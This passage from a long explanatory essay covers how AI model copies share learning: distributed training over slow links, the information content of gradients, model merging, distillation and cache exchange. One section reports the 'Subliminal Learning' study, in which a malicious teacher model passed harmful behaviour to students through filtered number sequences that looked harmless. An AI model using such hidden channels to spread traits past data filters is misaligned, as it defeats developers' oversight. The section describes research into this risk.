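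DiLoCo's successors reduce other delays. Streaming DiLoCo sends the weights a portion at a time while training continues, so the links never carry a whole model at once. Decoupled DiLoCo doesn't wait for every site. A central program merges updates from whichever sites have reported, giving more influence to those that have processed more data, and a site that breaks down rejoins later. The Google team simulated 1.2 million chips that each failed about once a year. Training in eight separate groups kept 88% of the computing time useful, compared with 58% for a conventional system that could regroup around failures. A model with 5 billion weights, trained on a trillion tokens under those conditions, averaged 69.8 on tests of language ability, and its conventionally trained equivalent averaged 69.7.

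*Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reports a further simulation with eight data centres, in which the new method needed 0.84 billion bits a second, compared with 198 billion for conventional training. The team also trained a real model with 12 billion weights across four regions of the United States, using connections of 2 to 5 billion bits a second, and finished more than 20 times faster than conventional synchronisation would have.

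Larger models have trained over slower connections. In *DiLoCoX*, Qi, Zhu and colleagues (2025) trained a model with 107 billion weights over a network carrying a billion bits a second. Training ran 357 times faster than ordinary averaging would have allowed. Lidin and colleagues trained Covenant-72B, which has 72 billion weights, over the public internet on 1.1 trillion tokens. Anyone with suitable hardware could join. Up to 20 sites contributed to each update, and at least 70 took part over the whole run. The sites trained for 20 minutes and then spent about 70 seconds synchronising.

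On a broad test of academic knowledge, Covenant-72B scored 67.1%, against 65.6% for LLaMA-2-70B, a model of similar size that Meta trained conventionally on nearly twice as much text. LLaMA-2-70B did better on a test of everyday inference, scoring 84.3% to Covenant-72B's 80.6%. Lidin and colleagues caution that the two models' data and training recipes differed. LLaMA-2 also dates from 2023, so the result is better evidence that training over the internet works than that it can match today's leading models.

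Copies can even share what they learn without computing a common average. In Cagnasso and colleagues' method, each copy sends a small selection of its weights to a few others, and the partners change every round. With 16 copies, each sends 0.125 numbers per weight instead of 1.875. They tested the method on a model of only 134 million weights, where it did better than the other decentralised methods they tried.

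### Trillions of bits

Hinton's figure of trillions of bits a second is a fair description of the traffic between copies in a large cluster, where many links work at once. A single data-centre link can carry 400 billion bits a second. Developers commonly store each weight as a 16-bit number, so a model with a trillion weights takes up 16 trillion bits, which one such link would move in 40 seconds. Conveying the same number of bits by human speech would take about 13,000 years at 39 bits a second, the higher of the estimates.

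But how much can the receiving copies learn from those bits? Before each step, all the copies have the same weights. A gradient is the result of a fixed calculation on those weights and a batch of data, so any copy that had the data could do the calculation itself and get the same gradient. The gradient therefore can't contain anything about the world that wasn't already in the data. (Information theorists call the general rule the data processing inequality.)

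Suppose a batch contains 4 million tokens, and each carries only 2.5 bits of new information, since the model can already predict most of what it reads. The whole batch then carries 10 million bits. The gradient took up 16 trillion bits, 1.6 million times as many.

Both assumptions are realistic. *Overcoming the Communication-Performance Tradeoff in LLM Pretraining* (2025) reports that Covenant-72B's batches were about 8 million tokens. Schaipp quotes an analysis of earlier training runs which implies that even an infinitely large model with unlimited data would be left with about 2.6 bits of surprise per token. The figure for real models is somewhat higher, especially early in training. Even if the batch contained ten times as much information as assumed, the gradient would still be 160,000 times larger than the information it carries.

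Ten million bits is also a generous estimate of what a model could learn from the batch. The 2.6 bits are the part of the text that would stay unpredictable however much the model learned, such as an author's choice between "large" and "big". A model can memorise these choices, but that won't help it with anything else.

By this measure, the machines' lead is large but much smaller than Hinton's figures imply. In each round of Covenant-72B's training, 20 sites together processed about 236 million tokens, or 590 million bits at 2.5 bits each. A round took a little over 21 minutes, so each copy benefited from at most about 460,000 bits a second. That is roughly 12,000 times as fast as speech at 39 bits a second, or 46,000 times as fast as Hinton's 10. His rates imply a ratio of at least a hundred billion. Covenant-72B used modest hardware, and a leading company's cluster would process more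 text per second, but it would need to process a million times more to reach Hinton's ratio.

### How far an update will shrink

If gradients contain so little information, engineers should be able to compress them heavily without harming the model. Lidin and colleagues divided the weights into blocks of 4,096 and sent only the 64 largest changes in each block, using 2 bits for the size of each change and 12 bits for its position, or 0.22 bits per weight overall. Each site added what it hadn't sent to its next update, so small changes could build up until they were large enough to send. This reduced each update from 2.3 trillion bits to about 16 billion. The text used to compute the update contained only about 30 million bits of information, so the compressed update was still some 500 times larger.

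Cruder compression can't shrink updates as far without harming the model. Decoupled DiLoCo rounded every number in an update from 16 bits to 4, and the model's error rose by only 0.09%. With 2 bits it rose by 32%, and with 1 bit by 83%. Covenant-72B managed with about a ninth of the space that 2-bit rounding takes, so these larger errors probably come from what rounding discards at every exchange, not from a minimum amount of data that the copies need to send.

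Reddy (2026), in *A Link Budget for Learning*, simulated training across four sites and found that a very small model trained to completion needed 5 bits per weight, while a language model early in its training needed only 1. Hinton's estimate that copies with a trillion connections exchange about a trillion bits also works out to about 1 bit per weight. Nobody has yet measured what a language model needs late in training under Reddy's conditions. In the simulation's compressed updates, each group of 32 numbers shared one scale. The language model tolerated errors in 1% of the bits for individual numbers, but errors in one in a million of the scale bits ruined the run.

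*SparseRL-Sync* (2026) reports that about 99% of a model's weights stay the same in each reinforcement learning update, so sending only the changed weights reproduces the new model exactly with about a hundredth of the traffic. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) attributes the unchanged weights to small update steps and the limited precision of 16-bit numbers. A change smaller than the gap between two neighboring 16-bit values can disappear in rounding.

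Another way to shrink an update is to restrict its form from the start. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small add-on. A network's weights are arranged in tables, and LoRA builds the change to each table by multiplying two thin tables. For a table of 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, a full update has 16.8 million numbers, while the smallest LoRA update, called rank 1, has 8,192.

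Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret* argues that full updates are wasteful because they use "a terabit of weights to represent updates from a gigabit or megabit" of data. In its experiments, a model with 8 billion weights learned mathematics by reinforcement learning. Rank-1 LoRA, which trained an add-on of only about 3 million weights, did as well as changing all the weights. LoRA fell behind when the training data contained more information than the add-on could hold. Both results fit the idea that the amount of information determines how large an update has to be.

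### A bit for each attempt

Reinforcement learning needs so little room because each attempt yields so little information. A model may write thousands of tokens of working and learn only whether its final answer was right. If the chance of success is p, the result carries

p × log₂(1/p) + (1 − p) × log₂(1/(1 − p)) bits

A success-or-failure result provides at most 1 bit of information on average, when the two outcomes are equally likely. With a 1% chance of success, it provides only 0.08 bits on average, because failure is nearly certain.

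Thinking Machines Lab applied the maximum of 1 bit per attempt to real training. Its own mathematics run used about 10,000 problems with 32 attempts at each, so the model could have absorbed at most 320,000 bits from the results. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a Chinese model that learned to reason through reinforcement learning alone, made 5.3 million attempts, so it received at most 5.3 million bits. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) describes a variant of LoRA that can reduce what a model learns this way to as little as one adjustable number.

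Tan, Du and Feng (2026) compared the two kinds of learning in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* They planted random numbers, as "secrets", in some of the training answers. When the model learned by imitating the answers, it stored 92% of the information in the two-digit secrets. When it learned from scores on its own attempts, it stored none, because it almost never guessed a secret and so never received a reward for one. On simple addition, where both methods reached the same accuracy, imitation left the weights with about three times as much information about the particular examples.

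Reinforcement learning works well despite providing few bits, which *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) presents as a puzzle. Part of the explanation may be that a model that has already read most of what people have written about mathematics needs only a little information about which of its methods work, just as the doctor needed only a few bits to think of Addison's disease. A few bits can be worth far more than a very large number of others, so neither Hinton's trillions nor the much smaller totals here measure the value of what the copies share.

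### What a whole model can hold

The limit on what a gradient can contain applies to copies that already have the same weights. A machine that has never held the model has no shared weights to work from, and the complete file of weights gives it everything the model learned in training.

Researchers measure how much a file can hold by training models on random material. In Tan and colleagues' version, each sequence has 64 tokens drawn at random from 2,048, so it contains exactly 64 × 11 = 704 bits and doesn't help predict any other sequence. If a trained model can predict a sequence well enough to encode it in 200 bits, it must have stored the other 504. The researchers add more sequences until the total number of stored bits stops rising.

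*How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) found a capacity of about 3.6 bits per weight in models with 500,000 to 1.5 billion weights. Tan and colleagues measured 3.95 when they trained all the weights of a small model, and between 2 and 3.4 for LoRA add-ons. Allen-Zhu and Li had earlier used invented facts instead of random sequences and found about 2 bits per weight, as *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) reports. Capacity can be much lower, as in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026), where a different small network stored only about 0.8 bits per weight.

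At 2 to 4 bits per weight, a model with a trillion weights can store 2 to 4 trillion bits. That is at most a quarter of the 16 trillion bits in its file, but loading a finished model onto a new machine can still transfer trillions of bits of real content. Zheng and Meister calculated that a person could take in 30 billion bits over a century of continuous attention, so the model can store about 70 to 130 times as much.

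Even a model of that size can't store all of its training data. Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* estimates that GPT-4 has about a trillion weights and was trained on about 10 trillion tokens. At 2.6 bits a token, those tokens contain 26 trillion bits, so a model that can store 4 trillion bits could retain at most about 15% of that. Much of what it discards is accidental wording that isn't useful to it.

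### Computing that the copies are spared

Developers send gradients even though the data behind them is much smaller. Covenant-72B's vocabulary has 262,208 tokens, so 19 bits are enough to identify any one of them. A batch of 4 million tokens would come to 76 million bits without compression, and the 400-gigabit link would deliver it in a fraction of a millisecond. Every copy could then calculate the full gradient itself, and nobody would need to send 16 trillion bits.

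The reason is the amount of computing. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per weight for every token. For a trillion weights and 4 million tokens, that is 24 million trillion operations. Suppose that each copy runs on hardware capable of 10,000 trillion a second. A copy that had to process the whole batch would take 40 minutes. If 1,000 copies divided the batch between them, each would finish its share in 2.4 seconds. They would then have to exchange gradients, which is why developers give each copy many fast links and why compression is worth the trouble. (Many of the largest models use only some of their weights for each token, which reduces the computing but not the principle.)

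A result can be worth sending even if it contains no new information. For example, finding two large prime numbers from their product can take an enormous amount of work. The product determines the primes, so in the strict sense, telling someone who has the product what the primes are adds no bits, but it saves them all of that work. A gradient likewise saves the other copies the work of computing it. In reinforcement learning the saving per bit is even larger, because a copy may have to write thousands of tokens to obtain one bit, and the others can use the result without making the attempt.

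Sharing weights or gradients is also useful when the data itself can't be shared. Hospitals and companies may be willing to share an add-on trained on clinical notes or customer conversations that they would never publish. As Tan and colleagues warn, the add-on may contain some of the private text, though its capacity limits how much.

Copies that learn together can speed up training by at most a factor equal to their number, and by a good deal less beyond the critical batch size. That limit doesn't apply to a machine that receives a finished model, because it gets the model's abilities without any training. A student who receives a textbook still has to read it. With the same hypothetical hardware and 10 trillion tokens of text, one copy would take about 190 years to train, and a thousand copies would take about 70 days, ignoring communication time. Another machine could then load the trained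 weights in 40 seconds over a single 400-gigabit link.

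## Can models that were trained separately be combined?

Loading a trained model's weight file onto a machine replaces the model that was there before. A hospital with a good medical model and a law firm with a good legal one can exchange files without either getting a model that is good at both. People were already arguing in 2008 about whether AIs could pool what they had learned separately.

### The 2008 dispute

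Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of AI, and Robin Hanson, an economist, debated on the blog Overcoming Bias how machines would overtake people. Yudkowsky expected a single AI to improve itself very quickly and far surpass everything else. Hanson expected many AIs to improve together, in an economy where they traded knowledge and skills. Much of their disagreement therefore depended on how easily AIs could make these trades.

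Yudkowsky, in *Permitted Possibilities and Locality*, argued that combining separately developed AIs would be very hard. AI projects in 2008 had such different designs that nobody could transfer one system's knowledge to another. Even two AIs running the same program would have trouble, he thought. If each saw an apple for the first time, formed its own concept of it and built further ideas on that concept, their thoughts would be "effectively written in a different language". They could start to build a common language by looking at one apple together, but cheaper computing would make it easier to share the raw data and let each AI redo the learning. He made an exception for AIs deliberately built to exchange content with others of the same code family, and he doubted that translation would remain an obstacle for superintelligences in the long run.

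He was even more pessimistic about people. He called the barrier to sharing an AI's improvements with a biological brain "essentially absolute", so people in Hanson's economy would be like a country that nobody could invest in and that couldn't adopt new technology. Easy trade among AIs would therefore make it more likely that AIs as a group leave people behind, even though it would make it less likely that one AI leaves the others behind.

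Hanson replied three days later in *Shared AI Wins*. He wrote that new technologies start out in a very wide variety of styles and then settle on a standard design. He said that researchers with grand visions ignore compatibility, while commercial software makers work hard at it. He also argued that loners who start from scratch rarely beat groups that share improvements.

A review posted on the forum LessWrong in 2023, *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, sided with Hanson on this part of the debate. ("Foom" was Yudkowsky's word for the rapid takeoff.) By then, most AI developers had settled on one design, the transformer. They routinely reused parts of one network in another, for instance when adapting a language model to handle images, and hobbyists were averaging the weights of image generators.

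Several commenters took the opposite view. One wrote that exchanging knowledge between two language models seemed "approximately impossible" except by training one on the other's outputs. Another pointed out that developers mostly retrain their systems from scratch and throw the old ones away. A third replied that averaging works for language models if they share their starting weights and the early part of their training. The first answered that this condition rules out the vast majority of pairs. Another suggestion was that nobody bothers to combine large language models because they were all trained on much the same text.

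The review was right about the standard design, which Yudkowsky had not expected. But a standard design is not enough for combining models that were trained separately, and a network with two hidden units can illustrate why.

### Why averaging can fail

Many networks use a function called relu, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0. Network A has two hidden units. The first computes relu(x), the second computes relu(−x), and the output is the first minus the second. For x = 3 the output is 3 − 0 = 3, and for x = −3 it is 0 − 3 = −3, so the network always outputs x. Network B is Network A with its two hidden units swapped.

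| | Network A | Network B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight from the input to unit 1 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Weight from the input to unit 2 | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| Weight from unit 1 to the output | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Weight from unit 2 to the output | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| Output for x = 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 |

Both networks are perfect, and they know exactly the same thing. Their average outputs 0 for every x.

Two units have only two possible orders, but the number of possible orders for a layer of 4,096 units has more than 13,000 digits. Every order gives a network that behaves identically, and nothing makes training runs that start from different random weights arrive at the same one. This is close to Yudkowsky's problem of the apple, since both networks have the concept but store it in different places.

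One remedy is to reorder the units so that they match before averaging. Swapping B's units turns it into A, and the average then works perfectly. In *Git Re-Basin* (2022), Samuel Ainsworth and colleagues automated this for real networks. They matched each unit in one image classifier with its nearest equivalent in another that had been trained independently, reordered the second classifier's units to match, and averaged the two with no increase in error. But this required unusually wide networks, and the method relies on a one-to-one correspondence between units, whereas two networks may distribute the same computation across their units differently.

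The other remedy is a common starting point. In *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2020), Jonathan Frankle and colleagues made two copies of a network at different points in its training, then finished training each copy on the same data in a different order. Averaging the finished copies usually failed if the network was copied at the very beginning, but worked if it had first trained for long enough, which for small image classifiers was a few per cent of the whole run. This is apparently because early training settles which unit does what.

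Fine-tuning means training a finished general model further on a narrower task. Versions fine-tuned from the same model easily meet this condition because they share all of its original training. Nearly all successful merges combine such versions.

### From soups to specialists

The first striking success combined models that had all learned the same task. In *Model soups* (2022), Mitchell Wortsman and colleagues fine-tuned a large image classifier many times with different settings and averaged the weights of the resulting models. The averaged model did better than the best individual one and set a record of 90.94% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition.

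In *Branch-Train-Merge* (2022), Margaret Li, Suchin Gururangan and colleagues applied the idea to language models. They trained specialist models on 64 kinds of text, all branching from a common model. Together, the specialists matched a conventional model trained with 2.5 times as much computing, but this required keeping every specialist and combining their predictions. Averaging the specialists into a single model didn't work as well.

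In *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* (2022), Gabriel Ilharco and colleagues subtracted the original model's weights from a specialist's and called the difference a task vector. Adding several task vectors to the original model gave it several skills at once, and subtracting one could remove a behavior, such as producing toxic language.

Averaging two specialist models causes problems when training has moved the same weight in opposite directions. Suppose training raised a weight by 0.4 in a mathematics specialist and lowered it by 0.3 in a coding specialist. The average change is +0.05, so the merged model loses nearly all of what each specialist learned at that weight. Researchers call this interference. TIES, a method that Prateek Yadav and colleagues published in 2023, first discards each specialist's smallest changes. For each weight, it then picks the direction with the larger total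 change and averages only the changes in that direction. In this example the weight would rise by 0.4, which keeps the mathematics specialist's change and discards the coding specialist's.

### How many models, and how much is lost

Wang, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Model Merging Scaling Laws in Large Language Models*, built 10,866 merged models from up to nine specialists in subjects such as algebra, biology and code. The original models had between 500 million and 72 billion weights. With k specialists in the merge, the average error in predicting text from all the subjects followed a simple rule:

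error = floor + A ÷ (k + b)

The floor and A depend mainly on the size of the original model, and b is small. If b is ignored, going from one specialist to two removes half of the error above the floor, going to five removes 80% and going to nine removes 89%. Wang and colleagues likewise found that the first five or six specialists provided most of the benefit. Larger models had a lower floor and were easier to merge. Merged models performed nearly as well as a single model trained on all the subjects, and the merging itself took almost no computing. *Why Do More Experts Fail?* (2025) offers a theoretical reason for the diminishing returns, at least for specialists trained with LoRA: the room for further useful changes to the weights runs out.

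Merging can improve the average score over nine subjects even when the merged model scores well below each specialist in that specialist's own subject. Cao, Ran and colleagues (2026) measured this shortfall in *An Empirical Study and Theoretical Explanation on Task-Level Model-Merging Collapse*. They merged specialists eight at a time, with five methods, and the merged models typically scored 10 to 25% below the specialists.

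The losses varied widely by task. In a model with 7 billion weights, plain averaging reduced accuracy at judging whether a film review was positive from 96.0% to 94.5%. Accuracy at judging whether two questions mean the same thing fell from 88.0% to 63.2%, about what a model would score by always answering no. In another set of 25 groups of eight LoRA specialists, only one group stayed within 10% of the originals. The mix of tasks in a group mattered far more than the merging method.

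Their explanation is that some tasks need the network to represent the same input in incompatible ways, a conflict that no method of averaging can resolve. If the representations that two tasks need are a distance Δ apart, the best compromise is the midpoint, Δ/2 from each, which gives a squared error of Δ²/4. With more tasks and d dimensions, the squared error can in theory be up to Δ² × d ÷ (2(d + 1)), or about half of Δ² in a large network.

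Training specialists for longer can also make the merged model less accurate. *From Memorization to Parameter Interference* (2025) compared language specialists after 256 and 2,048 steps of fine-tuning. The longer training raised the specialists' average accuracy from 78.2% to 81.9%, but lowered the accuracy of the merged models by at least 2.4 points with every merging method. This complicates the idea of an economy in which each AI studies one subject deeply and then pools the results, because deep study moves a model away from the starting point it shares with the others.

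In *Predicting and Repairing Merge Collapse in Large Language Models*, Lee, Eo and colleagues (2026) found a way to predict the worst failures from the weights alone. They measured interference at each weight as the average of the squared changes minus the square of the average change. For the changes of +0.4 and −0.3, that is 0.125 − 0.0025 = 0.1225, so averaging destroys 98% of the original strength. Their score combines this figure with the number of specialists and how strongly the merge applies the averaged change. Among 22 merges, a threshold on the score identified five of the seven that had fallen far below the original model, with no false alarms. The threshold then correctly predicted the outcomes of 12 of 14 new merges.

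They also repaired the bad merges by shrinking all the averaged changes and deleting those too small to stand out from the interference. Their closest study was of a mathematics and a coding specialist with 7 billion weights each:

| Model | School mathematics (%) | Competition mathematics (%) | Writing short programs (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics specialist | 83.8 | 53.6 | 34.1 |
| Coding specialist | 82.4 | 41.4 | 59.8 |
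| Plain average | 23.0 | 5.8 | 13.4 |
| Repaired merge | 82.4 | 30.2 | 51.2 |

The repaired merge is as good as the coding specialist at school mathematics, which both specialists could already do. It is worse than either specialist at competition mathematics.

This seems to contradict Cao and colleagues, who had found that measures of conflict between weights hardly correlate with failure. But they tried only ratios and angles, such as the share of weights that moved in opposite directions. Lee and colleagues also found such measures useless, and their own score depends on the absolute size of the disagreement. That may explain the difference, though the two groups also merged different models.

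### Training one model from many teachers

Merging weights takes almost no computation, which may be why it loses so much of what the separate models learned. *Branch and Consolidate* (Liang, Qu and colleagues, 2026) compared merging with distillation on six specialist models, all trained extensively from the same 35-billion-weight model. The original model averaged 70.10 on the specialists' tests, and the specialists averaged 73.67 in their own fields. The best merging method scored 71.61, which is 42% of the specialists' gain, while distillation scored 73.57, or 97%.

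Their procedure is on-policy distillation, in which the student learns from its own attempts. For example, the student writes an answer to a reasoning problem. The reasoning specialist then processes that answer and, at every point, produces its own probabilities for what should come next. The training software adjusts the student's weights to bring its probabilities closer to the specialist's. Other specialists do the same for questions in their fields. Liang and colleagues chose mostly questions that a specialist had answered correctly and the common model had not. They started from the average of all seven models, so merging was a useful first step, although it worked poorly as the final one.

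The main training run used about 42,000 new questions, plus repeats of those the student got wrong. Combining models this way therefore takes some extra training, but very little compared with training a model from nothing. It also requires hardware that can run the teachers. *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes combining twelve teachers of 250 billion weights each. They couldn't all fit on the graphics chips together, so the software kept copies in ordinary memory and loaded each one in turn. *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) reports that the Chinese company DeepSeek used more than ten teachers for its V4 model.

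So leading developers now train specialists separately and pool the results, roughly as Hanson described. But the specialists in these projects all descend from one model inside one organisation, which is the exception Yudkowsky allowed for. *Strong Starts, Simple Recipes* (2026) points out that a shared design and vocabulary make both merging and this token-by-token kind of distillation possible.

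A student model can learn more from an unrelated teacher's full list of probabilities than from its top answer alone, if the student can use the list. When an image classifier gives a badly written 2 a 90% chance of being a 2 and an 8% chance of being a 7, the student also learns that the digit looks somewhat like a 7, which the label "2" wouldn't show. Such lists can't be compared directly between language models with different vocabularies, so developers usually train the student on the teacher's written answers. This works with any pair of designs, even if the teacher belongs to another company and its weights are secret.

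The student may lose some of its old knowledge during distillation. *Fantastic Gains and Where to Find Them* found that standard distillation has trouble adding a teacher's strengths to an already trained image model without making it worse overall. When the student instead imitated the teacher on some examples and an earlier version of itself on the rest, it could gain from nearly any other model, including weaker ones.

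### Skills transfer more easily than facts

A student model may answer more questions correctly after learning from a teacher either because it learned new facts or because it got better at using facts it already had. It is hard to tell which from test scores, so Tang and Yang (2026) designed an experiment to separate the two in *On-Policy Distillation Teaches New Skills but Not New Knowledge*.

The "facts" were 25 tables that assigned a random digit to every pair of digits, so a model could get an entry reliably only by having learned it. The "skill" was combining several look-ups in the right order. In a chain, each step uses the previous step's result. In a tree, the model must work out separate branches, remember the results and combine them later, as in (2 + 3) × (4 + 5). The students began by learning 20 tables and how to follow chains. They had not learned the other five tables and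 almost always failed on trees.

Tang and Yang then made teachers from the same starting model. One learned the five missing tables, another learned trees using only the old tables, and a third learned both. An untrained copy served as a control. They repeated the experiment with four models from three families, ranging from 600 million to 7 billion weights.

Students of the tree teacher solved 79.1% of trees with shapes that neither they nor the teacher had trained on, compared with 0.7% for students of the control. Students of the table teacher solved only 13.1% of single look-ups in the new tables and 0.5% of chains of these look-ups. The students that failed on these chains laid out their steps correctly but filled in the wrong digits.

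The cause was the formula for measuring how far the student is from the teacher. Let s be the probability that the student gives to a possible next token, and t the probability that the teacher gives it. On-policy distillation normally adds up the first of these expressions over all tokens, and older methods the second:

reverse: s × log(s ÷ t)

forward: t × log(t ÷ s)

The reverse formula weights each token by the probability the student already gives it, so a correct answer to which the student gives almost no probability barely counts. Suppose the teacher gives the correct digit a 99% chance and the student gives it 0.1%, with both spreading the remainder evenly over the nine wrong digits. The gradient of the forward formula then pushes the correct digit's score up about 86 times as hard as the gradient of the reverse formula.

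When Tang and Yang switched to the forward formula, accuracy on the new tables rose from 11% to 54% in one model and from 33% to 94% in another. Mixing the two formulas improved both facts and skill in the one model they tried it on. The paper's title is therefore too broad, because the obstacle is the usual formula rather than learning from a model's own attempts.

They confirmed the pattern on real questions. A teacher that had studied 809 facts from 2026 answered 84.6% of questions about them, but after ordinary on-policy distillation its student answered only 9.6%, slightly fewer than the 11.3% it answered before. On competition mathematics, the teacher scored 43.8% and the student improved from 17.4% to 23.9%, so even for a skill, distillation closed only about a quarter of the gap. Liang and colleagues also used the reverse formula, so their 97% may overstate how much of the specialists'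 factual knowledge the student picked up.

Tang and Yang found that learning facts and learning the skill changed the weights in almost perpendicular directions. In the model they examined layer by layer, the changes for facts were largest in the final layers, and those for the skill were largest in the early and middle ones. Such changes should interfere with each other very little when merged, though Tang and Yang didn't test this.

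### Traits hidden in numbers

Facts can be hard to pass on deliberately, but models can pass on other traits, such as preferences, without anyone intending it. In *Subliminal Learning*, Alex Cloud and colleagues (2025) instructed a teacher model to love owls and had it continue lists of random numbers. They removed every answer that contained anything except numbers in the required format, and fine-tuned a student model on 10,000 of the rest. The student named the owl as its favourite animal 12% of the time before this training and more than 60% of the time afterwards. Control students, trained on numbers from a teacher with no such instruction, showed no comparable change.

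Cloud and colleagues found the same effect with a more worrying trait. They used a teacher that had become malicious after training on insecure computer code, and they also deleted numbers with sinister associations, such as 666. The student still gave harmful answers to about 10% of ordinary open-ended questions, compared with less than 1% for the controls.

The effect mostly vanished when teacher and student came from different base models. For example, numbers from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 nano did nothing to a model from Alibaba's Qwen family. Traits did pass between GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, but according to Cloud and colleagues, those two models started from the same weights. Only a network with matching weights responded to the numbers, which suggests that the numbers had no hidden meaning that any reader could in principle decode.

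The reason is easiest to see with a single weight. If the teacher's training moved it from 2.4 to 2.6, a student still at 2.4 can match the teacher's output more closely by moving towards 2.6, whatever the input is about. Cloud and colleagues proved a version of this for networks of any size. If the teacher has taken one small enough training step from the shared starting point, a student that imitates it on any data can't move further from the teacher. If the student's units are in a different order, matching the same outputs requires different weight changes, and the student doesn't acquire the trait.

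They also showed the effect in a small image network. A student learned to recognise handwritten digits although it never saw a digit in training and imitated only outputs unrelated to digits. This again worked only when the student started from the teacher's initial weights.

This is useful to anyone hoping to share knowledge between related models, because the student can learn more than the examples appear to contain. It is also a risk, because filtering the examples may not keep out what the developer doesn't want. Ordinary prose may pass a preference to a wider range of models than numbers do, because the preference can influence word choice in ways that any model could pick up.

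### Exchanging internal states

Two models can also work together without either changing its weights. As a language model processes text, each layer turns every token into lists of numbers, which the software stores in a cache so that the model can reuse them. Normally, one model passes information about a document to another by writing a summary, which the second model then has to process. In *Cache-to-Cache* (2025), Tianyu Fu and colleagues instead trained a small network to translate one model's cache into a form that another could use and to combine it with the second model's own cache. Accuracy was about 3 to 5 percentage points higher than when the models communicated in text, and answers took about half as long.

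*Communicating Activations Between Language Model Agents* (2025) describes an even simpler method, which pauses one model partway through its calculation, combines its internal numbers with another model's, and lets the calculation continue. The method needed no extra training and improved results by up to 27% compared with exchanging written messages, while using less than a quarter of the computation.

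These messages are much longer than the text they represent. In Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion weights, the cache takes up about 1.2 million bits for each token, while 18 bits are enough to identify the token itself. Sending the cache therefore makes the message about 65,000 times longer and improves accuracy by a few points. The receiving model also loses what it gained when the software clears the cache.

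Fu and colleagues also had to train a translator for each pair of models. Ten models would need 90 translators to cover every direction, and each new version of a model might need new ones. A translator whose numbers are very close to the right ones on average may still be useless if the remaining errors fall where the receiving model is most sensitive.

### Are models coming to represent things alike?

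Translation would be much easier if all capable models ended up representing the world in the same way. Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed that they do in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024). Using a set of captioned pictures, they listed which pictures an image model represented as most similar and which captions a language model represented as most similar, then compared the lists. The better the language model was at modelling language, the more the lists overlapped. They suggested that both models are learning about the same world, so they have fewer ways to differ as they improve. But even the best pair scored only about 0.16 on a scale where 1 would mean identical lists.

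Some practical evidence supports them. Jack Merullo and colleagues (2022) connected an image model to a language model with only a linear map, which multiplies one list of numbers by a table of weights to get another, and the language model could then describe pictures. The connection worked best with an image model that had been trained on captions. Rishi Jha and colleagues (2025) learned to translate between the numerical summaries that different models produce for a text, without any examples of the same text summarized by both. This goes beyond what Yudkowsky thought possible.

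However, Fabian Gröger and colleagues argued in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) that common measures of similarity rise automatically as networks get larger. After they corrected for this, most of the apparent convergence in the overall arrangement of items disappeared. Models still placed the same items near each other, but at different distances.

Even complete agreement on this point wouldn't make it possible to combine unrelated models by averaging their weights. Networks A and B represent every input with the same two numbers in a different order. They would therefore be identical on any measure based on which inputs a network represents similarly, but averaging their weights still produces a network that outputs 0.

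## Do AI systems in use learn from one another's experience?

As of late 2026, AI systems in use mostly don't learn from one another through their weights. Averaging, merging and distillation all happen in training, and developers normally leave a released model's weights unchanged until the next release. Two copies serving different customers therefore learn nothing from each other's work unless someone passes it on as text.

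### Fixed weights

According to Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, each model name that a customer can request, such as claude-opus-5, refers to one set of weights that never changes, and an improved version gets a new name. Customers may still notice small differences because the software around the model, including safety filters, can change. OpenAI promises in *GPT-6 Astra*, a reference page for programmers, that the performance and behaviour of a fixed version will stay consistent, which would be hard to manage while changing the weights.

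*In-Cell Learning* (2026) argues that the main drawback of updating a model in use is "loss of certification", not the computing required. Over time, a released model accumulates benchmark results, safety reviews, integration tests and outside approvals, all of which apply only to that exact version. If the developer changes its weights, nobody has tested the model that is now running.

### One lesson from one session

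Suppose a bookkeeper asks ChatGPT to combine some bank statements. The model reads 03/04 as 4 March, and the bookkeeper explains that this bank puts the day first. For the rest of the conversation the model gets the dates right.

After that, ChatGPT may keep the correction if the bookkeeper has memory turned on. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* says ChatGPT can draw on saved notes, past chats, files and connected email accounts, but doesn't retain every detail. Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization* reports that, by OpenAI's own figures, factual recall rose from 67.9% in 2025 to 82.8% in 2026.

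Memories belong to one account, and OpenAI's *Memory FAQ (Business Version)* rules out transferring them, even to other people in the same company's workspace. So a colleague's copy of the assistant can make the same mistake with the same bank an hour later.

The lesson could also reach other copies through training. OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* says the company may train on conversations from personal accounts unless the user opts out, but doesn't train on business customers' data by default. Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* says the company may train on consumers' chats if they allow it, or if its safety systems flag the chats. When a user clicks the thumbs-up or thumbs-down button, Anthropic may keep the whole conversation for up to five years and train on it. BGR's *Anthropic Will Train Claude On Your Chats* reports that work, government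 and education accounts don't contribute to training. If the bookkeeper's firm pays for a business account, the lesson probably stays within that account.

With a personal account, the lesson can only appear in a new model. GPT-6 Astra came out in September 2026 with knowledge of the world up to 30 April. Anthropic's *Models overview* lists a knowledge cutoff of June 2026 for Claude Fable 5.2, which came out in November. These dates suggest a delay of around five months, although developers may add users' conversations later in training than ordinary web text. Training would also average the correction with many other examples, so the next model might become slightly more careful about date formats but is unlikely to know which format this bank uses.

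### Catastrophic forgetting

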